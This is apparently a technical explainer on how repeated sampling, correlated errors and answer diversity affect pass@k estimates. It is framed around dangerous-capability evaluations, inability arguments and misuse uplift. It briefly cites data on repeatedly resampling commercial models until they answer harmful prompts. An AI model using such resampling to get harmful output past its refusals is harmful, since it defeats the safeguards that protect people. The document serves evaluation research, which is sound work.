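# Correlated errors and output diversity as limits on filtering unreliable language models

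## When choosing among many answers helps and when it cannot

Filtering, also called selection, means drawing several outputs from a language model for one prompt and keeping the one that looks good. It lets a person get useful work out of an unreliable model if at least one of the outputs is right and the person can tell which. Filtering can fail when the model's errors are correlated, meaning that they fall on the same tasks, or take the same wrong form, more often than they would by chance. It can also fail when the outputs lack diversity, because extra outputs add nothing if they change the wording but repeat the same content.

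The problem matters most in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a task on a single attempt, the evaluator cannot tell whether drawing fifty answers would help a skilled user, who may recognize a good one on sight.

The evaluator wants to know the misuse uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other means available to them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring it under three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people working with the model. Developers who expect little uplift often make an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe to release because it lacks the capability to do serious harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives a strong form of this argument, in which the system would be too weak to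 be dangerous even if its weights were public and every restriction were removed. The usual evidence is that the model fails at proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the steps of a real attack.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks. In it, "cannot uplift" means that the system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or better. The developer must also show that the evaluators drew out the model's abilities as fully as the threat requires. Testing one attempt per task would hardly meet that standard if the attacker can make a hundred. Inability arguments can also stop holding as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards because it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training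 who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Samples, temperature and training

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. One complete output is called a sample, or attempt. The temperature setting controls how random the picks are. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and higher settings increase the chance of picking less likely ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that the variation between runs on the same task shrinks towards nothing as the temperature approaches zero. Drawing more samples at a temperature near zero therefore provides almost no new answers to choose from.

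The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into two main stages. Pre-training on a large, varied dataset produces a base model. Post-training then refines that model for use. One method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and training reinforces the correct ones. Both stages affect which answers a user is likely to find by sampling.

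### One task, many attempts

Fix a task, a prompt and the settings, and let p be the per-task success probability, the chance that one sample solves the task. A sample fails with probability 1 − p. The software draws each sample without regard to the others, so k samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a set of tasks, pass@k is the expected share of tasks on which at least one of k samples is correct. Researchers don't know p, the probability that a single sample is correct on a given task, so they estimate pass@k from a finite batch of scored samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a large study of repeated sampling, calls pass@k "coverage".

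With p = 0.1, a single sample solves the task one time in ten. Ten samples give a 65% chance of at least one success, twenty give 88% and fifty give 99.5%. Reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p samples: 29 when p is 0.1, 299 when it is 0.01 and 2,995 when it is 0.001. A low p therefore means that filtering needs more samples, but success is impossible only when p = 0.

### Two models with the same score

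Suppose two models, Even and Split, each succeed on an average of 10% of first attempts across 100 tasks. Even has a success probability of p = 0.1 on every task, while Split has p = 1 on ten tasks and p = 0 on the other ninety. An evaluator who runs each task once gets about the same score for both and cannot tell them apart.

A user who draws fifty samples per task and can reliably recognize a correct answer would get solutions to 99.5% of the tasks from Even. With Split, the user would get solutions to only the same ten tasks, or 10%, however many samples they drew, because Split fails every time on the rest. For someone who can filter, Even is close to a fully capable model, while Split is no more useful than it was with one sample per task.

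For a fixed prompt, the software draws samples independently from both Split and Even, so once the task is known, one sample's failure doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. Split's samples become correlated when someone pools tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose a task is chosen at random and we don't know which one it is. If Split fails once, the task must be among the ninety it never solves, so the next sample will fail too. After the same failure from Even, the next sample still has a one in ten chance of success.

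The intraclass correlation puts a number on this. Choose a task at random, draw two samples, and score each 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let m be the mean of p over the tasks. Each score equals 1 with probability m, so each has variance m(1 − m). For a given task both samples are right with probability p², and the average of p² over tasks exceeds m² by exactly the variance of p. That excess is the covariance of the two scores, which gives

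intraclass correlation = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

For Even, p never varies, so the correlation is 0. For Split, the mean of p² is 0.1, so Var(p) = 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. The denominator is also 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the correlation is 1. A correlation between 0 and 1 is the fraction by which one failure on a random task lowers the chance that the next sample succeeds, from m to m × (1 − the correlation).

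Real models fall between the extremes, and on some tasks they are closer to Split. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts, and found a median intraclass correlation of 0.744 (range 0.59 to 0.95). On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. They used a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than is common in pass@k work, and warn that the results may not carry over to higher temperatures.

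Chance plays a larger role in tasks with more steps. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested models with web search on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and measured correlations between attempts from 0.304 to 0.774. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest level, where 6.6% of its attempts were correct. They treat such a low correlation as a sign of poor reliability, which is fair if the agent will be run only once. But it helps someone who filters many attempts, because by the rule above, a failed attempt lowers the chance of success on the next one only from 6.6% to about 4.6%.

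### Small chances and no chance

The intraclass correlation doesn't show whether a model has a small chance of solving the tasks it usually fails or no chance at all, and an evaluator needs to know which. Two more invented models, Half and Faint, illustrate this. Half has p = 0.5 on twenty tasks and p = 0 on eighty. Faint has p = 0.54 on seventeen tasks and p = 0.01 on eighty-three. Both score 10% on the first attempt and have a correlation of 0.44.

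| | Even | Split | Half | Faint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| pass@1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| pass@10 | 65% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| pass@50 | 99.5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| pass@500 | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99.5% |

With ten samples per task, Half and Faint solve similar numbers of tasks. With five hundred, Faint solves nearly all of them, while Half solves no more than it did with ten. The variance of p depends mostly on the tasks a model does well, and it barely changes whether the chance of success on the rest is one in a hundred or zero. But that difference determines how much a user can gain by drawing many samples.

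Something close to Faint occurs in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates of the individual problems imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. For nearly all of those 44, however, p is small rather than zero. Brown and colleagues, whose published samples Iyengar uses, drew many more samples per problem, and coverage reached 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44% at 10,000. An evaluator who stopped at ten might have concluded that the model could not solve those 44 problems at all.

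Sometimes drawing more answers seems not to help at all. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Brown and colleagues raised the share of problems solved by the small model Gemma-2B from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. All eight models of the older Pythia family stayed at zero over the same range, possibly because their training data held less code. Even this does not prove that p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is exactly 0. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every sequence some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. But no user has unlimited samples, so a p of one in a billion is no more useful in practice than a p of 0. Whether sampling helps depends on how p compares with the number of answers a particular person can draw and check.

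### The filter that never errs

All of these figures assume a perfect filter. The pass@k metric counts a task as solved if any of the k samples is correct, whether or not anyone could identify the correct one, so it is an upper bound on what selecting from those samples can achieve.

For some tasks, selection can find a correct answer whenever the samples contain one. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if it is valid, so it can pick out a valid proof from ten thousand attempts. On other tasks, selection can fall far short of coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. In the MATH experiment, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44% between 100 and 10,000 samples, while the best automatic selection method that Brown and colleagues tried improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting, one of those methods, picks the most common answer, so it misses a right answer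 that appears only once in a thousand samples.

Iyengar gives the exact limit for a simple kind of imperfect filter. Suppose the filter accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the user submits one of the accepted answers at random. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the submitted answer is right rises towards

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

and goes no higher. This is simply the share of accepted answers that are right. Take a filter that accepts every right answer and only 5% of wrong ones. On a task with p = 0.1 the limit is 69%, against the 99.5% that pass@50 promises. With p = 0.01 it falls to 17%, because false alarms now far outnumber the real finds. So the tasks on which filtering has most to add, the ones with small p, also need the most accurate filter. A user of Faint with this filter would get far less than the table suggests.

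Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, filtered model-written programs with ordinary unit tests, then ran a much more thorough set of tests on those that passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. Some weaker models could not match a stronger model's single attempt, no matter how many samples they were allowed. When wrong programs that passed the filter were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and with a high enough penalty it could be zero.

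A skilled person may judge better than a set of unit tests, but has limited time. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) illustrates this limit in a harmless setting, using professional tasks that take an expert 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's draft takes 109 minutes. GPT-4o produced a draft better than the expert's 12.5% of the time. An expert who kept resampling until a draft was good enough would work at less than half the unaided speed, spending about fourteen hours on review to avoid less than seven hours of work. With GPT-5, at 39%, the same routine would be 1.39 times faster than working alone. Even these estimates favor resampling, because they assume that the model's average success rate applies to every task. If the rates are uneven, an expert who never gives up will spend most of the review time on tasks the model cannot do.

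### Repairing a wrong answer

pass@k is a ceiling on selection only, and the user can do other things. Someone who finds an answer with one bad step can fix the step, or take the sound half of one answer and the sound half of another. They can also rewrite the prompt, which amounts to setting a new task with a new p. Split might be useless on its ninety failures, or it might be a single correction short on every one of them. Its pass@k would be 10% in both cases.

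The value of repairing a failed draft depends on how long the repair takes. *GDPval* assumes that the expert redoes the draft from scratch, in which case trying GPT-5 once makes the work 1.12 times faster. If repair took no time, only the model's few minutes and the review would remain, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review time limits the speedup to 3.6 times. The true speedup with repair could lie anywhere between these figures, and finding it takes trials in which people work with the model rather than counts of correct samples. Vaccaro and colleagues want such trials run alongside trials of the model alone, partly to separate what human judgment and iteration contributed from what the model had nearly finished by itself.

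## Measure how success grows with the number of attempts

Plotting pass@k against k shows whether a model is closer to Even, whose curve climbs to nearly 100%, or to Split, whose curve stays flat. With 16 samples per task, an evaluator can measure the curve only up to k = 16 and has to extrapolate to estimate pass@1,000.

### Estimating pass@k from a batch of samples

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples for each task and count the tasks with at least one success. The result is noisy, because each task contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced a better estimate, which later studies adopted. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests. For each problem they drew n = 200 samples, counted the number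 c that passed the tests, and estimated pass@k for values of k up to 100 as the average over problems of

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of groups of k samples, chosen from the n drawn, that contain only failures. If one of ten samples is correct, 126 of the 252 ways to choose five samples leave it out, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

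Putting the measured success rate, 0.1, into the formula for a known p underestimates pass@k on average. For five attempts, it gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%. The failure rate (1 − p)^k curves upward as a function of p, so when measured rates scatter around the true p, the overestimates of failure outweigh the underestimates. The estimator of Chen and colleagues is unbiased, so its average over many repeated batches equals the true pass@k.

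This estimate works only for k up to n, since ten samples, for example, contain no group of eleven. No other formula based on c avoids this limit. With n samples, the chance of each possible count c is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the average value of any estimate computed from c is a polynomial of degree at most n. The true value, 1 − (1 − p)^k, has degree k, so the two cannot agree for every p when k is larger than n.

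Estimates are also noisy when k is close to n. For a task with p = 0.01 and n = 100, the estimate of pass@100 is 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 if none did, while the true value is about 0.63. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, as does drawing more samples than the largest k of interest.

The best sampling temperature depends on the number of attempts. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for one attempt and then raises k will underestimate what a user can get by filtering. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem, each sample had a 0.005 probability of being correct, so a hundred samples would include a correct one only 39% of the time.

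### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from a hundred to 10,000. The models they used in 2024 are now old, but researchers still use the published samples to test ways of forecasting how success grows with the number of attempts.

"Large Language Monkeys" tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 128 problems from GSM8K (grade-school math), 128 from MATH, 130 formal problems from MiniF2F whose proofs a computer can check, and the programming problems of CodeContests. Every sample used the same prompt and settings. The paper also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix a reported bug in a real software project. The model got 250 attempts per bug, each a full session of reading and editing code with tools.

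The table gives some of the results. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, computed the figures for the two Llama models from the published samples.

| Tasks | Model | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 100% (10,000) |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48% | 98% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

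With repeated attempts, a much weaker model overtook the best system at the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with a single attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

These figures depend on the scoring as well as on the models. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code, so a wrong answer could pass by luck given enough attempts. The results were similar after they removed those problems. The CodeContests tests had the opposite fault, rejecting some correct programs for 35 of the 122 problems the researchers could check. The math scoring checked only the final answer, so a lucky guess would count. The researchers read 105 GSM8K solutions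 by the smaller Llama model that were marked correct and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Fifteen of these solutions came from problems with a p of 10% or less, the problems that drive growth at large k. Eleven of the fifteen were sound, one was not, and the other three answered a problem whose official answer was wrong.

On most tasks, coverage grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with the formula pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b), where a and b are constants for each model and task. The formula fit most curves well but fit others poorly, notably the smaller Llama model's curve on MiniF2F. Models of the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale, so going from one level of coverage to another took about the same multiple of samples for each model in a family.

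### Why the average improves so slowly

On a single task, the failure rate (1 − p)^k should fall exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern on each of 128 MATH problems, using the Pythia samples of Brown and colleagues. But the average over the problems followed a power law, in which failure falls in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. They tracked the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate once failures are rare. They found the same contrast in data on repeated attempts to make commercial models answer harmful prompts.

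The difference comes from tasks with a tiny p. After k samples, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks with p well above 1/k and has probably not solved those with p well below it. So the average failure rate is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that share is 1/k, and the exact failure rate is 1/(k + 1). If p is concentrated near zero, the share shrinks more slowly as k grows.

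The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, makes this precise. Its density at p is

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β), the Beta function, is the constant that makes the total equal 1. A small α puts many tasks near p = 0, and α = β = 1 gives the even spread. To find the average failure rate after k samples, multiply the density by (1 − p)^k and integrate over p. The multiplication only changes the exponent β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integral is another Beta function:

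average failure = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

The Beta function B(α, β) equals Γ(α)Γ(β) / Γ(α + β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Substituting this and canceling Γ(α) gives

average failure = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

For large k, the first bracket stays constant and the second approaches k^(−α), so failure falls as a power law with exponent α.

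If α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the average p is 25%, and the model still fails about 11% of the tasks after 100 samples and 1.1% after 10,000. If every task had p = 0.25, fewer than one in a trillion would remain unsolved after 100 samples. As Bay and Yearick point out, halving the failure rate under a power law takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, which is four times as many in this example. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted Beta distributions to the curves of Brown and colleagues and found a typical exponent of about 0.35, so halving the failure rate takes about seven times as many samples. For the Pythia models on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues measured exponents from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest.

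The result does not depend on the Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that average failure falls as k^(−b) whenever the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. If no tasks have a p near zero, average failure also falls exponentially, as it did for Llama 3 8B in the harmful-prompt data, where every prompt succeeded within the budget. If some tasks have a p of 0, average success levels off below 100%. The hardest tasks determine success at large k, so a model that leads at k = 1 can trail at k = 1,000, as some models trained with RLVR do against their base models.

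A coverage curve alone does not prove this explanation. Levi fitted the same curves about as well by assuming that every task has the same p and that later attempts depend increasingly on earlier ones. For plain repeated sampling, uneven tasks are the better explanation, because the software draws each sample independently. Bay and Yearick also compared five runs of 256 samples per problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems. Each problem's success rate varied between runs by little more than chance would produce.

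### Forecasting from a small test

Drawing 1,000 samples for every task takes a lot of compute, so evaluators try to predict pass@k at large k from fewer samples. The common method plots the negative logarithm of pass@k against the number of samples, with both axes on logarithmic scales, then fits a straight line and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this works badly. The fitting procedure requires independent estimates, but the estimates for different k all come from the same samples, and some are much noisier than others. A large group of moderately hard tasks can also dominate the curve at small k and hide a smaller group of very hard ones. On real data, the extended lines sometimes reached success rates above 100%.

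Schaeffer and colleagues proposed estimating the distribution of p and computing the curve from it. They sorted the measured success rates into bins, which let them include tasks with no successes, and fitted a Beta or similar distribution to the bins. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold compared with the straight line. Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning puts too much weight near p = 0, so forecasts of pass@k at large k are too low.

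They made two changes. First, they fit the Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task, choosing the α and β that make those counts most likely. Ten failures in ten attempts then count as evidence of a low p, and nobody has to decide whether p is 0. Second, they gave each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, because distinguishing a p of 0.25 from a p of 0.75 hardly helps to predict pass@1,000. They checked forecasts for k up to 1,000 against the results of 10,000 samples per problem on programming, math and harmful-prompt data, and their forecasts were more accurate than those of either older method.

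The improvement is real, but a Beta distribution has no group of tasks at exactly p = 0, so the forecast climbs towards 100% as k grows, whatever α and β the evaluator fits. This is a serious flaw for an inability argument, which depends on whether some tasks are out of reach. Kazdan and colleagues tried an artificial benchmark in which half the tasks had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0, so the true curve levels off at 50%. With equal numbers of samples per task, the forecast for k = 1,000 was too high. Concentrating the samples on the unsolved tasks quickly brought it to the right value, though a forecast for a much larger k would still drift upward. They also tested a version of the distribution with an explicit group of tasks at p = 0.

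### What a fixed number of samples per task leaves open

Any forecast combines the test counts with an assumption about the shape of the distribution. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) worked out how much can be determined from the counts alone.

Imagine a test that draws n samples for each of an unlimited number of tasks. The evaluator learns what share of the tasks had no successes, one success, and so on up to n. The share with c successes is the average over tasks of

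C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)

When multiplied out, this expression contains no power of p higher than p^n. The test can therefore give information about how p varies only through the first n moments of its distribution, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. The failure rate after k samples is the average of (1 − p)^k, which depends on the first k moments. If k is larger than n, the test has not measured all of them.

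The invented models of the previous section illustrate this. One sample per task gives only the average of p, which is the same for Even and Split. Two samples per task also give the average of p², which is 0.050 for both Half and Faint after rounding. Testing thousands of tasks twice each would barely distinguish Half from Faint, although their pass@500 scores are far apart.

With three samples per task, it is easy to construct two different benchmarks that give the same results. Let p be the model's chance of solving a task on one attempt. Suppose p varies evenly from 0 to 1 in the first benchmark, while in the second half the tasks have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. In both, the tasks split equally among zero, one, two and three successes, so testing more tasks would not reveal the difference. After 100 samples per task, the model would still fail 1% of the tasks in the first benchmark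 and practically none in the second. Singh and Singh give the same construction for 64 samples per task.

More tasks therefore cannot replace more samples per task, because they make the n averages more precise but do not provide the (n+1)th. Ordinary benchmarks estimate average accuracy, and for that purpose Bay and Yearick advise drawing about two samples per problem and using the rest of the budget for more problems. This is good advice for pass@1, but it leaves the evaluator with almost no information about pass@1,000.

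To measure the uncertainty on real tasks, Singh and Singh used the 10,000-sample results of Brown and colleagues. They calculated the success counts an evaluator would see with 16 or 64 samples per task and an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Then they found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 among all distributions of p consistent with those counts.

| Tasks and Llama-3 model | Failure at k = 16 | Range at k = 1,000 from 16 samples | Range at k = 1,000 from 64 samples | Failure at k = 1,000 from the full data |
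|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 33.1% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% | 6.73% |
| MATH, 70B | 19.3% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.08% to 3.19% | 3.14% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.80% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 84.2% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

With 16 samples per task, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts was between 1.5 and over 2,600 times the lowest. The largest ratio was for the 70B model on MATH, where pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 92% to almost 100%. The smallest was on CodeContests, where it could be anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%. An evaluator worried about misuse cares about successes, so the wider CodeContests range is more troubling despite its smaller ratio.

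Sixty-four samples per task narrowed all four ranges sharply, but this is not a general rule. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top of the range would still be 22% above the bottom. The GSM8K range is narrow because every problem but one has a p above 0.2, and that one, with 13 successes in 10,000 samples, accounts for all the remaining failure. Singh and Singh also built artificial benchmarks that combined the same nine hard tasks with different easy ones. With 16 samples per task, the ratio of the highest to the lowest failure rate ranged from about 2 to 27, depending on the easy tasks. The n averages also depend on the easy tasks, and some mixtures leave less information about the hard ones.

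Tasks with p between 1/k and 1/n are a warning sign, because the model often fails all n test attempts, yet a user making k attempts will probably solve them. For n = 16 and k = 1,000, these are the tasks with p between 0.1% and about 6%.

Singh and Singh also compared Beta forecasts, fitted to counts from 64 samples per task, with the full data, this time giving tasks with no successes a small positive p. The forecast of pass@1,000 was too low for both models on MATH (91.3% forecast against 93.4% actual for the 8B model, and 95.7% against 97.0% for the 70B model) and for CodeContests (27.7% against 31.9%). On GSM8K it was too high, with a forecast failure rate of 0.001% against an actual rate of about 0.2%. A smooth curve fitted to more than a hundred easy problems gives almost no probability to a very hard one. For an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, the three low forecasts are the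 worse mistakes, even though they are proportionally smaller.

The theorem assumes independent samples and treats the tasks as random draws from a larger pool. For a fixed list of named tasks, the evaluator can in principle estimate each p separately, but 16 samples leave each estimate very uncertain.

### After zero successes

Suppose 16 attempts at one task all fail. The chance of this is (1 − p)^16. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

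(1 − p)^16 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

A model that solves the task 17% of the time would still fail all 16 attempts in one test out of twenty. At that rate, a user who makes fifty attempts is almost certain to succeed.

After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of success per attempt is roughly 3/n, which is 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. Whatever n is, a user who also makes n attempts could have up to a 95% chance of at least one success, because at the bound the chance of n failures in a row is about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that a user making 1,000 attempts has at most a 10% chance of solving the task, an evaluator would need about 28,000 failures without a success. Fitting a distribution to results on other tasks would allow a stronger conclusion from fewer samples, but only if the unsolved task resembles those tasks.

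Even very large tests don't fully settle whether unsolved problems have p = 0. On CodeContests, the 70B model failed to solve 87 of 140 problems in 10,000 attempts each. If all 87 have p = 0, the failure rate across the 140 problems at k = 1,000 is 71.3%. If each of the 87 has p of about 1 in 20,000, which for practical purposes fits the data as well, the rate is about 68%.

For a whole benchmark, Singh and Singh derive a simple bound from the share of tasks with no successes. If exactly 60% of the tasks remain unsolved after 16 samples, then

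0.6^(1000/16) ≤ average failure at k = 1,000 ≤ 0.6

The average failure rate over 1,000 attempts is at most 60%, because extra attempts can't make a solved task unsolved. For the lower limit, let X be a task's chance of failing 16 times in a row. Its chance of failing 1,000 times in a row is X^62.5. X averages 0.6 over the tasks and X^62.5 curves upward, so the average of X^62.5 is at least 0.6^62.5, or about 10^(−14). Pass@1,000 can therefore be anywhere from 40% to nearly 100%.

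Both ends correspond to possible models. A model like Split, with p = 1 on 40% of the tasks and p = 0 on the rest, stays at 40% however many samples are drawn. A model like Even, with p = 0.031 on every task, also solves 40% of the tasks after 16 samples, but solves essentially all of them after 1,000. The evaluator could distinguish the two by counting successes on each task, since Split would succeed on all 16 attempts at each task it solves and Even usually on just one. The bound ignores those counts, so it is wider than it needs to be, but it is easy to calculate and requires no assumption about how p varies across tasks.

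A real benchmark adds sampling error. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen tasks remain unsolved, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 50% to 70%, and the lower bound on pass@1,000 drops to 30%.

### What to report

Singh and Singh recommend separating direct estimates, ranges consistent with the data, and model-based forecasts. For k up to the number of samples per task, an evaluator can report Chen and colleagues' estimate. For larger k, the evaluator should give the range of values compatible with the counts, or a confidence bound such as the one above. The evaluator can include a forecast next to the range if they name the model behind it and show how well that model predicted results not used to fit it.

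Comparing the forecast with the range can reveal a bad assumption. For the 8B model on MATH with 64 samples per task, the range for pass@1,000 calculated from the counts is 93.2% to 93.4%, while the Beta forecast is 91.3%. The two calculations treat problems without successes slightly differently, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The rest shows that the true distribution of p is not a Beta distribution.

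The report should also state the prompt, temperature, length limit and scoring method, since changing any of them changes p. The evaluator should choose the largest k before testing, based on how many answers the user could draw and check. If that number is fifty, drawing fifty samples for each task gives a direct estimate of the success rate, without a forecast.

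## Check whether one model's failures are the same failure repeated

If a model fails a task in all fifty attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate p is about 6%, whether it gave fifty different wrong answers or the same one fifty times. But a model that has repeated one answer will probably keep giving it, while a model that has given a different answer each time will mostly produce new ones in the next fifty attempts, and one of those could be right. Counting successes doesn't reveal this difference, so someone has to read the failures.

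After fifty failures, any right answer must be one the model has not yet given. So p, the chance that the next sample is right, can't be higher than the chance that its answer is new. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the share of samples whose answer has appeared exactly once. The estimate works because samples come in random order, so the latest one is as likely as any other to have an answer that no other sample gave.

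Variety alone doesn't promise success. A model that guesses a ten-digit number will hardly ever repeat itself and will hardly ever be right.

### Group the answers by meaning

The procedure is to draw the samples, group answers that have the same meaning, count the groups and read the largest. A program can match numbers and multiple-choice letters directly, but it should first set aside outputs that contain no readable answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options, until the analysis excluded responses that matched none of the options.

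Sentences are harder to group because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They compare each new answer with one member of each existing group, using a language model to judge whether each of the two implies the other, given the question. If so, the new answer joins that group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.

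The grouping method can make errors. In one example, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although either would have answered the question. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared two versions of the method with human grouping. The two versions scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match. The evaluator should therefore check the large groups by hand. For long outputs such as programs, grouping by the mistake they contain is often more useful, since two programs can share a bug but little of their code.

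Semantic entropy summarizes the groups in one number. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, defined it as

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability that a sample falls in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. They calculated P(c) from the probabilities that the model assigns to the sampled texts. Where those are hidden, Farquhar and colleagues use the share of samples in each group, which works about as well. The result is 0 if all samples mean the same thing. With the count-based version, n samples can give at most ln n, so comparisons are fair only between equal numbers of samples.

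Althoubi uses the collision index, which doesn't have this flaw. It is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give answer a, the index is the sum of n_a(n_a − 1) over all distinct wrong answers, divided by n(n − 1).

The table applies these measures to three invented tasks with fifty failures each. On Stuck, the model gives the same wrong answer fifty times. On Scattered, it gives fifty different wrong answers. On Mixed, it gives one wrong answer thirty times and twenty others once each.

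| | Stuck | Mixed | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 21 | 50 |
| Share of samples in the largest group | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.87 | 3.91 |
| Collision index | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Estimated chance that the next answer is new | 0% | 40% | 100% |

Mixed would look stuck to someone who read only the most common answer, but two samples in five went elsewhere.

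Measuring consistency takes more samples per task than measuring average accuracy. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) works out how to divide a fixed number of samples between yes-or-no questions and repeats of each question, to best estimate how often a new sample disagrees with the model's usual answer. The questions and the repeats per question should both grow with the square root of the total number of samples. With 10,000 samples, the best split is about 63 questions with 160 repeats each.

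### Errors that appear in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives an equivalent answer in every sample. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Whenever a model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers implied one another.

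Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. They therefore failed less often, but resampling would fix a smaller share of their remaining failures.

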